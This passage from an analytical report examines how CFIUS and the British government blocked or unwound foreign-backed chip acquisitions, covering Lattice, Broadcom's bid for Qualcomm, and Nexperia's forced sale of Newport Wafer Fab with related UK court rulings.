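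Both statements can be true. The White House referred to the whole government, not just the armed forces. "No longer" also implies earlier sales, and military equipment can stay in service for decades. Lattice also sold many chips through distributors, so some could have reached government equipment without a direct sale. The White House did not say which agencies used the chips or what for, so it is impossible to judge how much the government depended on them.

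### Why mitigation failed

Lattice and Canyon Bridge offered conditions that Lattice's chief executive, Darin Billerbeck, called the "most comprehensive mitigation proposal ever proposed" for a foreign semiconductor deal. The proposal is not public, so nobody outside the talks can check his claim.

The merger agreement gives some idea of where the negotiations started. It allowed Canyon Bridge to walk away if CFIUS insisted on independent directors, a proxy to exercise the owner's rights, or other limits on its control of Lattice. Canyon Bridge could also refuse to give up programmable chip or wireless businesses with combined annual revenue of more than $10 million, about 2% of Lattice's expected 2016 revenue. Grand Chip, the bidder for Aixtron, had promised to accept much larger losses. Canyon Bridge was free to offer more than the contract required, and may well have done so during nine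 months of talks.

Accounts of the failure differ slightly. Lattice wrote that CFIUS had been "unable to come to an agreement with the parties", which could mean that CFIUS suggested terms and the companies refused them. Akin Gump's *President Trump Blocks Chinese-Funded Acquisition of U.S. Semiconductor Company* describes concerns that CFIUS could not resolve through mitigation. The stated reasons fit the second account a little better. Conditions can restrict access to designs or guarantee supply to the government, but they cannot change who funded the purchase, and CFIUS would have had to enforce them for as long as Chinese state money remained in the company.

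The evidence that would settle the question is probably classified. Lattice warned its shareholders that CFIUS deliberates without the parties, often relies on classified information and does not usually tell them the substance of its concerns. In January 2017, while the first review was under way, Lattice and the buyer were not aware of any material national security risk in the deal. According to Fortune (2017), American defense officials raised concerns about the deal, but it is not known what intelligence, if any, they had about CVCF.

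### Was the block justified?

The jobs promise was a weak argument for the deal, because more jobs in Oregon would not make a technology transfer less dangerous. The lack of military sales is more relevant, since it suggests that Lattice's products were not especially sensitive. But it does not address the concern about intellectual property. If the rivals' FPGAs are useful in weapons, a buyer who learns how to design FPGAs gains something of military value, whoever Lattice's customers are. The public documents do not show how much a buyer could have learned from a specialist in low-power chips.

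Supporters of the block could also point to China's wider plans. In January 2017, a council of presidential advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy posed "real threats" to American chip innovation and national security, and recommended closer scrutiny of Chinese-backed deals. Some of the other evidence against the buyer was weaker. China Reform Holdings had an indirect stake in an investment arm of China's main maker of rockets and strategic missiles, but this does not show that Lattice's designs would have reached the missile maker. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the fund's links to the state were "a red flag" but not "a deal killer".

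Simpson Thacher criticized the climate in which CFIUS made its decision. It said the departments that used to speak up for foreign investment, such as Treasury and Commerce, had lost influence, which it called "very shortsighted" for the economy. Lattice's shareholders lost a 30% premium. Other Chinese investors had proposed $9.00 a share in early 2016, but they never showed that they had the money.

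The public evidence gave the government good reason to see the Chinese state as the buyer. Believing that the purchase would have done serious damage, and that no conditions could have prevented it, mostly requires trusting CFIUS. Two administrations blocked Chinese-backed chip deals within ten months, so the concern looks less like one president's preference. But the two decisions were not fully independent, because many of the political posts involved in CFIUS reviews were still vacant in 2017, and career officials probably did much of the work on both cases.

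### Funds with less visible backers

The investors behind Canyon Bridge, the fund that tried to buy Lattice, were fairly easy to trace because there was only one to examine and the fund never hid that its money was Chinese. The announcement of the deal, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Lattice Semiconductor to be Acquired by Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, Inc*, said that the fund's initial funding came from limited partners in China, and journalists could find most of the other details in public filings.

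A fund with 50 investors would be harder to judge. Suppose a state-owned company supplies 15% of the money and the manager has many other clients. The argument that the investor must control the manager because it pays for everything would not apply. CFIUS would have to look for other kinds of influence, such as a veto over certain decisions or a right to technical information, and these may appear only in a side letter, a private agreement between the fund and one investor.

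In May 2023 CFIUS published guidance saying that it may require details of every investor in a fund, even passive ones (Covington, 2023). These include each investor's identity, share of the money and any government ownership, along with all side letters. So a fund manager who promises investors confidentiality can no longer expect to keep their names from CFIUS.

Knowing the investors' names may not be enough if one of them is a fund, or a company that holds its stake for someone else. CFIUS then depends on intelligence or on the parties telling the truth. The parties have a strong reason to be truthful, because a buyer that hides a state backer loses the safe harbor, and the President could order a sale years later.

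## Qualcomm, 2018: stopping a hostile bid before the shareholder vote

On March 12, 2018, President Trump prohibited Broadcom, a chip company incorporated in Singapore, from taking over Qualcomm, a San Diego company that develops wireless technology and chips for mobile phones. Qualcomm's board had rejected the bid, so Broadcom was asking shareholders to elect new directors. CFIUS postponed the election two days before it was due, and the President issued his order eight days later. *Broadcom's Blocked Acquisition of Qualcomm*, a commentary by Leiter, Schlager and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes this as the first time the government had blocked a deal before the companies signed an agreement.

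This is the only hostile bid among the American cases. It is also the best documented, because Qualcomm published CFIUS's orders and letters in its stock market filings. Companies can do this even though CFIUS itself has to keep such documents confidential.

### The offer and the fight for the board

Broadcom had few ties to Singapore. It began as a Hewlett-Packard business and became independent in 2005 as Avago, a Singapore company. In 2016 it bought a Californian chipmaker called Broadcom for $37 billion and took its name. According to Leiter and colleagues, most of its staff and facilities had stayed in the United States.

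On November 2, 2017, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, announced beside Trump in the Oval Office that the company would move its legal home to the United States. Four days later, Broadcom (2017) offered $70 a share for Qualcomm, 28% above Qualcomm's share price before rumors of a bid. Broadcom valued the deal at $130 billion, including debt and the cost of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker that Qualcomm was buying.

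Qualcomm's board unanimously rejected the offer. In December, Broadcom nominated candidates to replace all 11 directors, according to the National Law Review. It later reduced its slate to six, still a majority. In February it raised its offer to $82 a share, which Qualcomm (2018) rejected as too low and too uncertain to win regulators' approval. Broadcom then cut the offer to $79 after Qualcomm agreed to pay more for NXP. Qualcomm (2018) replied that this had made "an inadequate offer even worse".

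| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2, 2017 | Broadcom announces its move to the United States |
| November 6 | Broadcom makes its unsolicited offer |
| December 4 | Broadcom nominates directors |
| January 29, 2018 | Qualcomm asks CFIUS for a review |
| March 4 | The Treasury files its own notice, and CFIUS issues an interim order |
| March 5 | The Treasury explains its concerns in a letter |
| March 6 | Qualcomm opens its shareholder meeting and adjourns it for 30 days |
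| March 11 | The Treasury informs Broadcom that it has breached the interim order |
| March 12 | Trump prohibits the takeover |
| March 14 | Broadcom withdraws its offer and its candidates |

### Why a vote for directors counted as a takeover

When CFIUS stepped in, Broadcom was only collecting proxies, which are authorizations to vote on a shareholder's behalf. It had not bought Qualcomm or reached any agreement with it. But the CFIUS rules, *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), listed the acquisition of proxies as a type of transaction. CFIUS could review any transaction that "could result in" foreign control of a US business, so a foreign bidder could come under review without owning any shares.

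One objection is that Broadcom would not have controlled the new directors. It called them independent, and directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to that company and its shareholders, not to whoever nominated them. In principle, they could have voted against the merger.

CFIUS treated the election and the merger as one transaction. The interim order, reproduced in Qualcomm's *Form 8-K* (2018), describes the election of six directors as a step toward approving a merger agreement that Broadcom had already drafted and filed publicly. Even if the election alone would not have given Broadcom control, the merger would have.

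Three days before the President's order, Kirkland & Ellis published *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom/Qualcomm Fight*, in which the law firm saw a "colorable argument" that CFIUS had exceeded its authority because there was no agreed transaction. That argument looks weak because the rules at the time covered proposed deals as well as completed ones, mentioned proxies by name and had a special provision for hostile takeovers. CFIUS's willingness to use the rules this way was new. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.249 Transaction*, acquiring proxies still counts as a transaction.

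### How Qualcomm brought in the government

Buyers and targets normally file with CFIUS together, but the rules allowed any party to a transaction to file alone. Under those rules, the parties in a proxy fight were the bidder collecting the proxies and the company that issued the shares. Qualcomm could therefore file alone, even though it was trying to stop the transaction.

A target that files alone cannot know everything CFIUS wants to learn about the bidder, such as its owners and plans. The rules therefore called for full information about the target and whatever it knew or could reasonably find out about the bidder. This gives a target considerable influence over the early record, because it can list its own classified contracts and describe the bidder's intentions as it sees them. The Treasury's letter of March 5 includes one such claim, that "Qualcomm believes" Broadcom would change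 how it licensed its patents.

After Qualcomm filed its notice, CFIUS spent five weeks questioning both companies before it intervened. On March 4 the Treasury filed an "agency notice", which a CFIUS member can use when it thinks an unreported deal may raise security concerns. This notice covered the whole takeover, not just the campaign to elect directors that Qualcomm had reported. An agency notice takes effect as soon as CFIUS receives it, so a bidder cannot delay the review by withholding information.

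The two companies argued over how secret Qualcomm's request had been. In January, Qualcomm (2018) had publicly warned its shareholders that the bid carried national security risks. But Broadcom (2018) complained that Qualcomm had "secretly filed" the request and had not mentioned it at either of their February meetings. Qualcomm (2018) replied that the inquiry could not have surprised Broadcom, which had been in contact with CFIUS for weeks and had made two written submissions. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this did not answer the complaint, since Broadcom had known about the inquiry but claimed not to have known who started it.

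The law firm Sheppard Mullin called it "highly unusual" for one party to file with CFIUS without the other's knowledge, and even more unusual for CFIUS to intervene in a board election. Another firm, McDermott Will & Emery, concluded that Qualcomm's management had used CFIUS as a "winning defense".

Members of Congress also pressed for a review. Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the bill that became FIRRMA, wrote to the Treasury Secretary on February 26, and Representative Mike Gallagher and others followed on March 1. Kirkland & Ellis thought this pressure was partly why CFIUS acted.

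### The interim order

The interim order of March 4 was meant to keep things as they were while CFIUS investigated. It had three main terms:

- Qualcomm had to delay its shareholder meeting by 30 days and could not count any votes for directors in the meantime.
- Qualcomm's board could not accept a merger with Broadcom or do anything to bring one about.
- Broadcom had to give CFIUS five business days' notice before taking any action toward moving to the United States.

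The next day, CFIUS's *Modification of Interim Order* (2018) changed the first term so that Qualcomm would open the meeting as planned on March 6 and adjourn it immediately.

The order restricted Qualcomm as well as Broadcom. Even if Broadcom had raised its price enough to win over Qualcomm's board, the board could not have accepted. CFIUS could impose these restrictions without the President. In the order, it cited its power under Section 721 to set conditions that reduce a security risk while a case is pending. Kirkland & Ellis noted that CFIUS seldom issued interim orders and usually kept them for urgent cases.

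A delay can hurt a hostile bidder more than a friendly one. Lenders may not keep their commitments open indefinitely, and the target's board can use the time to improve its position. An analyst quoted in *U.S. security panel delays Broadcom-Qualcomm merger*, a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, said Qualcomm now had an "excuse to postpone their critical vote" and time to work on its purchase of NXP. The investigation also made the bid less credible. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Qualcomm's shares fell 3% as investors worried that the investigation would stop any takeover.

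### The Treasury's argument

CFIUS rarely explains its concerns in public. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter From Treasury Department To Broadcom And Qualcomm Regarding CFIUS* (2018) is an exception. It sets out two unclassified concerns. One is that Broadcom might disrupt the supply of Qualcomm's products to the US government. The other is a longer argument about research:

1. Broadcom would run Qualcomm for short-term profit, in a "private equity"-style way.
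2. It would therefore cut Qualcomm's long-term research spending.
3. Qualcomm would lose technical strength and influence over the standards for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks.
4. China, and especially the telecommunications company Huawei, would gain that influence.
5. Chinese dominance in 5G would harm American national security.

According to the letter, the harm would come from ordinary cost-cutting by a company that wanted to make money. The letter contains no accusation that Broadcom planned to give technology to China. In the Aixtron and Lattice cases, by contrast, officials worried about what a Chinese-funded buyer would learn.

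**Short-term profit.** The evidence that Broadcom cut costs aggressively was fairly good. The Treasury noted that research spending had fallen after Broadcom's earlier acquisitions, and that former employees accused the company of underinvesting in long-term products. It also cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over 12 years. That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because any company that grows by buying others will have a high one.

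The Treasury also worried about debt, since Broadcom had arranged $106 billion in loans. At 4% interest, for example, borrowing the full amount would have cost about $4.2 billion a year. Broadcom expected the combined company, including NXP, to earn about $23 billion a year after research costs but before interest, taxes and depreciation, so the interest alone would not have forced it to cut research. But Broadcom had promised to pay down its debt quickly, and a smaller research budget would have made that easier.

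Qualcomm paid for much of its research by licensing its patents to phone makers. Tan had called this business model "broken" and wanted to change it, but had not explained how. The Treasury still concluded that changes would "likely" reduce research spending, a stronger conclusion than its evidence supported. Qualcomm's licensing income was also at risk without a takeover. Broadcom's original offer listed legal proceedings, government investigations and customer disputes over Qualcomm's licensing among the risks of the deal.

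One could also object that Broadcom had little commercial reason to pay $117 billion for a technology leader and then ruin it. That holds for research that is profitable for the owner, but some research may benefit the country more than the company, for example by keeping a trusted American supplier at the front of a field. A profit-seeking owner would be tempted to cut that research first, and it was the kind CFIUS cared about.

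A 5G standard is a set of technical rules that lets phones and networks from different makers work together. Companies propose technologies for it, and a company that does more research has more to propose. If the standard includes a patented invention, everyone who builds compatible equipment needs a license. So it is plausible that deep research cuts would eventually weaken Qualcomm's influence over 5G standards. The effect would probably take years, and its size would depend on which projects Broadcom cut. The Treasury did not estimate the timing or size of the effect.

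**An opening for Huawei.** The Treasury wrote in its letter that Huawei owned about 10% of the patents essential to 5G and that Chinese companies were becoming more active in the standards working groups. But it gave no figures for other companies, so the letter does not show who was best placed to replace Qualcomm. A commentary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, defended the block but named Nokia as well as Huawei as a possible winner. If Nokia, a Finnish company, had gained most of Qualcomm's influence, American security would have suffered much less.

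To argue that Chinese influence over a standard would harm national security, the Treasury's letter relied on "well-known" American concerns about Huawei and other Chinese telecommunications companies. It did not explain how that influence would become a threat. Having patents in a published standard does not let a company spy on a network, though supplying the equipment might. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that helps shape the standard may find it easier to sell equipment.

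Each of these steps is plausible, but the conclusion requires all of them. If each had a 70% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 17% chance. This low probability matters less legally, because the word "might" in Section 721 allows the President to act even on an unlikely harm.

The concern about government supply was more concrete, because Qualcomm was the only source for some of its classified contracts with the Department of Defense. The Treasury did not explain why Broadcom would stop serving a paying customer, and Broadcom (2018) promised to continue Qualcomm's existing work for the government. CFIUS could also have protected supply through mitigation. The Federalist Society commentary cites the French company Alcatel, which bought the American company Lucent in 2006 on terms that restricted Alcatel's access to sensitive research at Bell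 Labs.

Research spending is harder to protect in this way. CFIUS could have required Broadcom to spend a minimum amount, but Broadcom could have met the target with projects that did little for 5G. Neither of the Treasury's published letters discusses conditions that would have allowed the takeover.

### The unnamed foreign entities

The Treasury also referred to risks from Broadcom's "relationships with third party foreign entities". It did not name the entities, and it said that much of its concern was classified.

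Lawyers suspected that the phrase referred to China. Kirkland & Ellis pointed to Broadcom's technology development agreements with Chinese parties, which seemed unrelated to Qualcomm. Freshfields thought of Huawei, but both Broadcom and Qualcomm did business with it, so the firm called the threat "unusually attenuated" in *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts*. Leiter and colleagues also found that Broadcom's apparent ties to China looked much like Qualcomm's.

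The classified evidence may have been stronger, but outsiders cannot tell. If officials knew of a relationship that gave a foreign government a hold over Broadcom, the argument about research spending may have been only the part they could publish. Still, the phrase shows that CFIUS considered Broadcom's business relationships as well as its ownership. All four earlier presidential orders had concerned Chinese buyers, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* notes. Broadcom was from a friendly country, and most of its shareholders were American.

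### The move to the United States

Broadcom planned to replace its Singapore parent company with an American one, a process called redomiciliation. The change needed approval from Broadcom's shareholders and a Singapore court. Broadcom argued that once the change was complete, CFIUS could no longer review the takeover.

Broadcom was probably right. A company incorporated in the United States is a foreign person only if a foreign person controls it, and Broadcom's largest shareholders were American investment firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard. Leiter and colleagues thought CFIUS would have found it "exceedingly difficult" to treat Broadcom as foreign after the move.

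Others were less sure. Kirkland & Ellis pointed out that CFIUS also considers informal kinds of control. The Federalist Society commentary argued that a change of legal home does not necessarily end a review already under way. It gave the example of Norinco, a large Chinese weapons maker, moving to the United States and then bidding for an American missile maker. Norinco could not escape review that way because the Chinese state would still control it, just as Chinese state money backed the Delaware companies that tried to buy Lattice. The example does not help much with Broadcom, which no foreign state was known to control.

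CFIUS could also have argued that Broadcom's move was a "device" to avoid Section 721, since Broadcom had announced it only four days before its bid. CFIUS's rules required it to disregard any such device. But the move was also part of an agreement Broadcom had negotiated with CFIUS over its earlier purchase of Brocade, an American network equipment maker, so it would have been awkward for CFIUS to call it an evasion.

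Broadcom might have argued that it was not foreign. The rules made an exception for companies incorporated abroad if they could show that US nationals ultimately owned most of their equity. Broadcom told Congress that 90% of its shareholders were in the United States. It does not seem to have relied on this exception in public, perhaps because an investment fund based in New York may hold shares for clients anywhere in the world.

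### Why timing decided the case

Broadcom had originally expected to complete its move to the United States by May 6, two months after Qualcomm's shareholders were due to vote. Under its draft merger agreement, it would not complete the purchase until after the move. If the vote had gone ahead and Broadcom's candidates had won, the new board could have signed the agreement in March, and Broadcom could have closed the deal later as an American company.

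The interim order postponed the vote to April 5. Broadcom then brought forward its move to the United States and announced that it expected to finish by April 3. That would have made it an American company two days before the vote, and CFIUS could have lost jurisdiction because of the delay it had imposed to gain time. Leiter and colleagues describe this as a "do-or-die moment" for the committee.

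The acceleration also led to a breach of the interim order. A second *Form 8-K* from Qualcomm (2018) contains a Treasury letter of March 11 that lists three actions Broadcom had taken toward the move without five business days' notice:

- On March 6 it applied to a court in Singapore, three hours after asking CFIUS for an emergency waiver and while CFIUS was still considering the request.
- On March 9 it took part in a hearing there, although CFIUS had warned it the day before that this would violate the order.
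- Also on March 9, it filed a document asking its own shareholders to approve the move and sent it to them.

A Broadcom spokeswoman told Reuters that the company was "in full compliance", according to *U.S. has ordered Broadcom to give notice of steps* in the Lincoln Daily News. Broadcom's defense was that it had announced the planned move in November and had kept CFIUS informed. This is not very convincing, because the order required notice before "any action" toward the move. CFIUS issued the order on a Sunday, and even if Broadcom had given notice the next morning, it would have had to wait until March 12.

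Broadcom also tried to win over Congress. In an open letter, it promised to create a $1.5 billion fund to train American engineers and not to sell any critical national security assets to foreign buyers. It also described plans to spend $3 billion a year on research and engineering. These promises addressed some of CFIUS's concerns, but the letter was not a binding agreement with CFIUS.

In a letter of March 11, the Treasury said the investigation had "so far confirmed" its concerns. It gave Broadcom until noon the next day to send any further information, and warned that CFIUS might refer the case to the President. Trump signed the order on March 12, the day Tan and other executives were due to meet senior CFIUS officials.

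CFIUS had up to 75 days for its review and investigation, but the President made his decision only eight days after the Treasury's notice. Section 721 allowed this because its time limits are maximums. CFIUS also gave Broadcom the kind of process the court in *Ralls* required. But Broadcom had only a week to answer the unclassified concerns, and its move to the United States gave CFIUS a strong reason not to allow more time.

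### What the President ordered

The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* makes the two findings that Section 721 requires. It does not mention 5G, research spending, Huawei or the breach of the interim order. Its main terms are:

- The takeover is prohibited, along with any substantially equivalent deal, direct or indirect.
- All 15 people listed as potential candidates on Broadcom's proxy card are disqualified from standing for election as Qualcomm directors, and Qualcomm may not accept votes for them.
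- Qualcomm must hold its shareholder meeting within ten days of giving shareholders formal notice.
- Broadcom must honor its commitments to shareholders who had already given it their proxies, as far as the order allows.
- Both companies must "immediately and permanently" abandon the takeover and report to CFIUS every week until they have done so.

The disqualification went beyond anything in the Aixtron and Lattice orders. If Trump had prohibited only the merger, Broadcom's candidates could still have won a majority on Qualcomm's board. Broadcom was seeking six seats, but the order disqualified all 15 people on the list, so Broadcom could not replace its candidates with others from it. Shareholders could still vote out the existing directors in favor of other people, but with the meeting due so soon, they had little time to find any.

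The President gave the bidders for Aixtron and Lattice 30 days to abandon their deals, but ordered Broadcom to stop at once. Two days after that order, Broadcom (2018) withdrew its offer and its board candidates. Qualcomm (2018) had already announced that its shareholder meeting would resume on March 23.

### National security or protection?

The first of critics' two main complaints was that the government had used a foreign investment law for industrial policy, meaning support for an industry or company it considers important. An American buyer could have borrowed just as much and cut research just as deeply, and CFIUS would have had no power to stop it. Freshfields and Leiter et al. both made this point. The timing added to the suspicion, because the administration was also introducing steel and aluminum tariffs on national security grounds.

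Freshfields also noted that the Federal Trade Commission was better placed to judge part of the question. The FTC was already investigating the takeover under competition law, and such investigations can consider whether a merger would reduce innovation. This is relevant to the President's finding that other laws were inadequate. But competition agencies look for harm to competition, so competition law might not have helped if Broadcom had cut research simply to save money, even if the cuts mattered greatly for defense.

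The second complaint was that CFIUS had protected Qualcomm's directors from their own shareholders. Broadcom called Qualcomm's request for a review a "blatant, desperate act" to keep the board in place. Qualcomm's behavior gives this some support. It had told shareholders that it was open to a merger at the right price and terms, although a higher price would not remove a threat to national security. According to Broadcom, Qualcomm also sent back a revised merger agreement on February 26, four weeks after asking CFIUS for a review, that did not make CFIUS clearance a condition of closing.

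CFIUS may still have been right, whatever Qualcomm's motives were. A self-interested company can report a real risk, and CFIUS has its own analysts and intelligence. CFIUS could also be justified in acting on a risk that domestic buyers pose too. Congress gave it power only over foreign takeovers, but being able to address only part of a problem is no reason to ignore that part.

CFIUS's concern about research predated this case. Section 721 lists American technological leadership among the factors to consider. Since at least 2012, the rules had required companies filing a notice to describe any plans by the buyer for "reducing, eliminating, or selling" research facilities. The Federalist Society commentary also argued that Broadcom might break up Qualcomm and sell its 5G business or patents. That danger is easier to connect to foreign ownership, although Broadcom had promised Congress not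 to sell critical assets abroad.

On the published evidence, the block looks like industrial policy with a national security purpose. The law allowed it, and the worry about losing a trusted 5G supplier was reasonable. But the public argument does not depend on Broadcom being foreign, and several of its steps have little evidence behind them. The classified file may have contained a much better case. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin limited what others should read into the decision by describing it, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision* (2018), as based on "this particular transaction only".

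### Broadcom as an American company

Broadcom completed its move to the United States in April 2018, less than a month after the order. It then bought several large American software businesses: CA Technologies later that year, Symantec's business security division in 2019, and VMware, whose software runs corporate data centers, in 2023. No president blocked any of these purchases.

These targets were less important to 5G than Qualcomm, so the purchases do not prove that the 2018 decision was wrong. They do show that CFIUS's power over Broadcom depended heavily on where the company was legally based. Broadcom's management and its approach to acquisitions had not changed much, but it could now buy American companies without a CFIUS review. If Broadcom had moved to the United States before bidding for Qualcomm, CFIUS would probably have had no power to stop the bid. It could not try again after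 the move because the order against taking over Qualcomm had no end date and also covered Broadcom's affiliates.

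## Newport Wafer Fab, 2021–2024: undoing a completed purchase

On November 16, 2022, the British government ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales. Nexperia had owned the whole factory for 16 months. The American government stopped the bidders for Aixtron, Lattice and Qualcomm before they completed their purchases, so Newport is better evidence of what a government can do once a foreign owner is in place. In 2025 the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, and China restricted the company's exports.

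### How Nexperia came to own the factory

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. It makes very large numbers of basic chips, such as diodes and transistors for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

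Nexperia bought the Newport factory in two steps. In March 2021 it acquired 14% of the shares and put two directors on the board, according to *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It bought the other 86% on July 5, 2021.

In a statement on the day of the order, Nexperia (2022) described the purchase as the rescue of an "investment-starved company". It wrote that it had repaid taxpayer loans and agreed to spend more than £80 million on equipment, and that the sellers had considered its offer the only viable solution. The Welsh government had publicly welcomed the deal. This is the company's own account, but it points to a difficulty with reversing such a purchase, which is that someone else then has to pay for the factory.

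### From no action to a call-in

When Nexperia completed the purchase, Parliament had passed the NSI Act, but it had not yet taken effect. Ministers probably had another way to intervene but did not use it. Morrison Foerster points to the Enterprise Act, an older merger law that allowed a minister to step in on public interest grounds.

Nexperia maintains that the government then reviewed the deal twice, once in the business department and once through the Prime Minister's National Security Adviser, and found no substantive reason to block it. According to Morrison Foerster, ministers and advisers decided either not to investigate or to delay an investigation. The difference matters because reversing a deal is harder to defend if the government has already examined it and found it safe than if it has put off a decision. In October 2021 the government said publicly that it was "monitoring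 the situation closely" and would use its powers "if appropriate", which fits Morrison Foerster's account better.

Critics in Britain kept calling for action, and in April 2022 members of the US Congress asked the President to press the British government to intervene. In May, the business secretary called in the purchase for a full assessment. Nexperia says it learned of the decision from press reports on May 25.

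Ministers had six months from January 4, 2022, when the NSI Act took effect, to call in earlier purchases they already knew about. They called in the Newport purchase about six weeks before that deadline.

The assessment then took almost six months. The Act allows 30 working days and a further 45 if the minister asks for them, and the two periods together would have ended in early September. It also allows more time if the buyer agrees in writing. Between the call-in and the order, Britain had three prime ministers, and three business secretaries were responsible for the case. Morrison Foerster attributes part of the delay to this turmoil.

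### Two risks that lay in the future

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which ran investment screening at the time, published only a short notice of its decision. BEIS's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) gives two risks to national security:

- **Compound semiconductors.** The Newport site might return to work on compound semiconductors, and the resulting technology and know-how might be used to undermine British capabilities.
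- **The South Wales cluster.** The site's location might give its owner access to expertise in the surrounding group of semiconductor organizations. The links between the site and the cluster might also keep the cluster out of future projects relevant to national security.

A compound semiconductor combines two or more elements, whereas most chips use silicon alone. One example is gallium nitride, whose military uses worried officials in the Aixtron case. The word "reintroduction" in the notice implies that Newport had done such work before but had stopped.

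Both risks concern what might happen at the site later. The notice contains no objection to the chips Newport was making in 2022 or to anything Nexperia had done there. Under the Act, the purchase must have created a risk, but the harm itself can lie in the future and need not be likely.

In CFIUS's terms, the notice also describes a vulnerability but omits the threat, the other half of the usual argument. It names Nexperia as the buyer and does not mention Wingtech or China, although the stated risks make little sense if the owner is simply a Dutch diode manufacturer. The American order on Lattice, by contrast, listed the owners up to a Chinese state-backed company.

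Compound semiconductor work would be a risk only if Nexperia restarted it, the resulting knowledge left the country or served a hostile purpose, and that knowledge was valuable enough to matter. A binding promise not to do such work would remove most of this risk, provided that the government could check compliance.

The worry about the cluster is harder to solve with conditions. Engineers in neighboring companies meet, change jobs and work on joint projects, and a rule about what one factory makes does not stop them from talking. The second part of this worry does not depend on what Nexperia does. The cluster loses work if defense customers avoid the area because one of its factories is Chinese-owned.

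The order allowed Nexperia to keep its original 14% stake. The government seems to have considered a small stake tolerable even though the factory would be in the same place with the same neighbors, which suggests that its main concern was control.

The government may have had other reasons for the order. Morrison Foerster notes that the business secretary, defending it in Parliament, appeared to regret that Newport was now making chips only for Nexperia. That concern is closer to industrial policy than to the risks in the notice, like the American concern about Qualcomm's research budget.

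### Nexperia's offer and the cost of the order

Nexperia had offered to stay out of the compound semiconductor work that worried the government. It had also offered the government "direct control and participation in the management of Newport". It complained that ministers "entirely ignored" these proposals. According to the company, nobody from the government visited the factory, and none of the three business secretaries answered its requests to talk.

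The complaint about a lack of dialogue is plausible, but officials may have studied Nexperia's offer and rejected it without telling the company why. The Act requires a minister to consider what the parties submit but does not require negotiation. Officials also normally prepare an assessment that compares a forced sale with milder remedies, according to *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024), a High Court ruling on another forced sale.

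More than 500 people worked at the factory, and many had raised concerns about a forced sale. Nexperia warned that the order put their livelihoods and more than £100 million of taxpayers' money at risk, but gave no breakdown of that figure in its statement. Because it had to sell, Nexperia also had little reason to continue with its plans for the site or keep investing in it.

In November 2023 Vishay, an American chipmaker, agreed to buy the factory for $177 million in cash, and the sale closed in March 2024. By then Nexperia had owned the whole factory for 32 months, half of them after the government had ordered it to sell. Nexperia kept what it had learned there, but this mattered less than it might have because the factory was not yet working on the technology that most worried the government.

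### How far British courts defer to ministers

Nexperia promised to challenge the order, but no court ruled on it. The first judgment on any final order under the NSI Act came in November 2024, after Vishay had taken over the fab. Two other buyers have pursued their cases to judgment. Like Nexperia, both had completed their purchases before the Act took effect.

| Company | Who stood behind the buyer | Purchase | Call-in | Order to sell | Time from purchase to order |
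|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newport Wafer Fab | Wingtech, a Chinese company | July 5, 2021 | May 2022 | November 16, 2022 | 16 months |
| Upp | Russian businessmen | January 21, 2021 | May 5, 2022 | December 19, 2022 | 23 months |
| FTDI | Chinese state-backed funds | December 7, 2021 | November 22, 2023 | November 5, 2024 | 35 months |

Upp was a small broadband company in the east of England. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, bought it as a shell for £100 and put £143.7 million into it. Before the purchase, a senior official told the group that she "could not imagine" the minister calling in the deal for review. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and Britain sanctioned several of the founders. The government ordered a sale because the Russian state might pressure them to spy on customers, disrupt the network or influence the company's strategy.

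LetterOne accepted that there was a risk but argued that milder measures would have been enough. Officials had considered a package that would have given the government a say over board appointments, restricted what LetterOne could learn about the network and funded outside audits. Mrs Justice Farbey ruled that the forced sale was proportionate. She held that Parliament had made ministers responsible for assessing national security risks and that courts were not equipped to do so.

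Several of her other conclusions would have mattered for Newport. The minister did not have to wait to see whether Russia would apply pressure, which also answers the objection that the Newport risks lay in the future. Fairness did not require officials to discuss remedies at length. The minister could also use the NSI Act without first trying other laws, such as those on telecommunications security, whereas in the United States the President must at least find that other laws are inadequate.

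FTDI, which is registered in Glasgow, designs chips that connect devices through USB ports. Five Chinese funds run by JAC Capital, a state-backed private equity firm, bought 80.2% of FTDI through a British holding company four weeks before the Act took effect. Two High Court judges upheld the order to sell in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025).

The buyer's most promising argument was that the government had missed the six-month limit for calling in a deal it knew about. In 2022 an official looking into a different Chinese company's plan to invest in FTDI found records showing that the holding company already owned 80.2%. The government closed that case when the plan fell through. The head of the Investment Security Unit noticed the completed purchase only on May 23, 2023, and the government called it in on the last day of the six months counted from that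 date.

The government argued that only the minister's own awareness counted. The judges held that awareness among the unit's staff could also start the time limit, as Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order* explains. But they accepted the official's evidence that she had been concentrating on the other deal and had not understood what the records meant. So the limit protects buyers less than it seems to, since the government kept its power over a purchase recorded in its own files and in the public company register.

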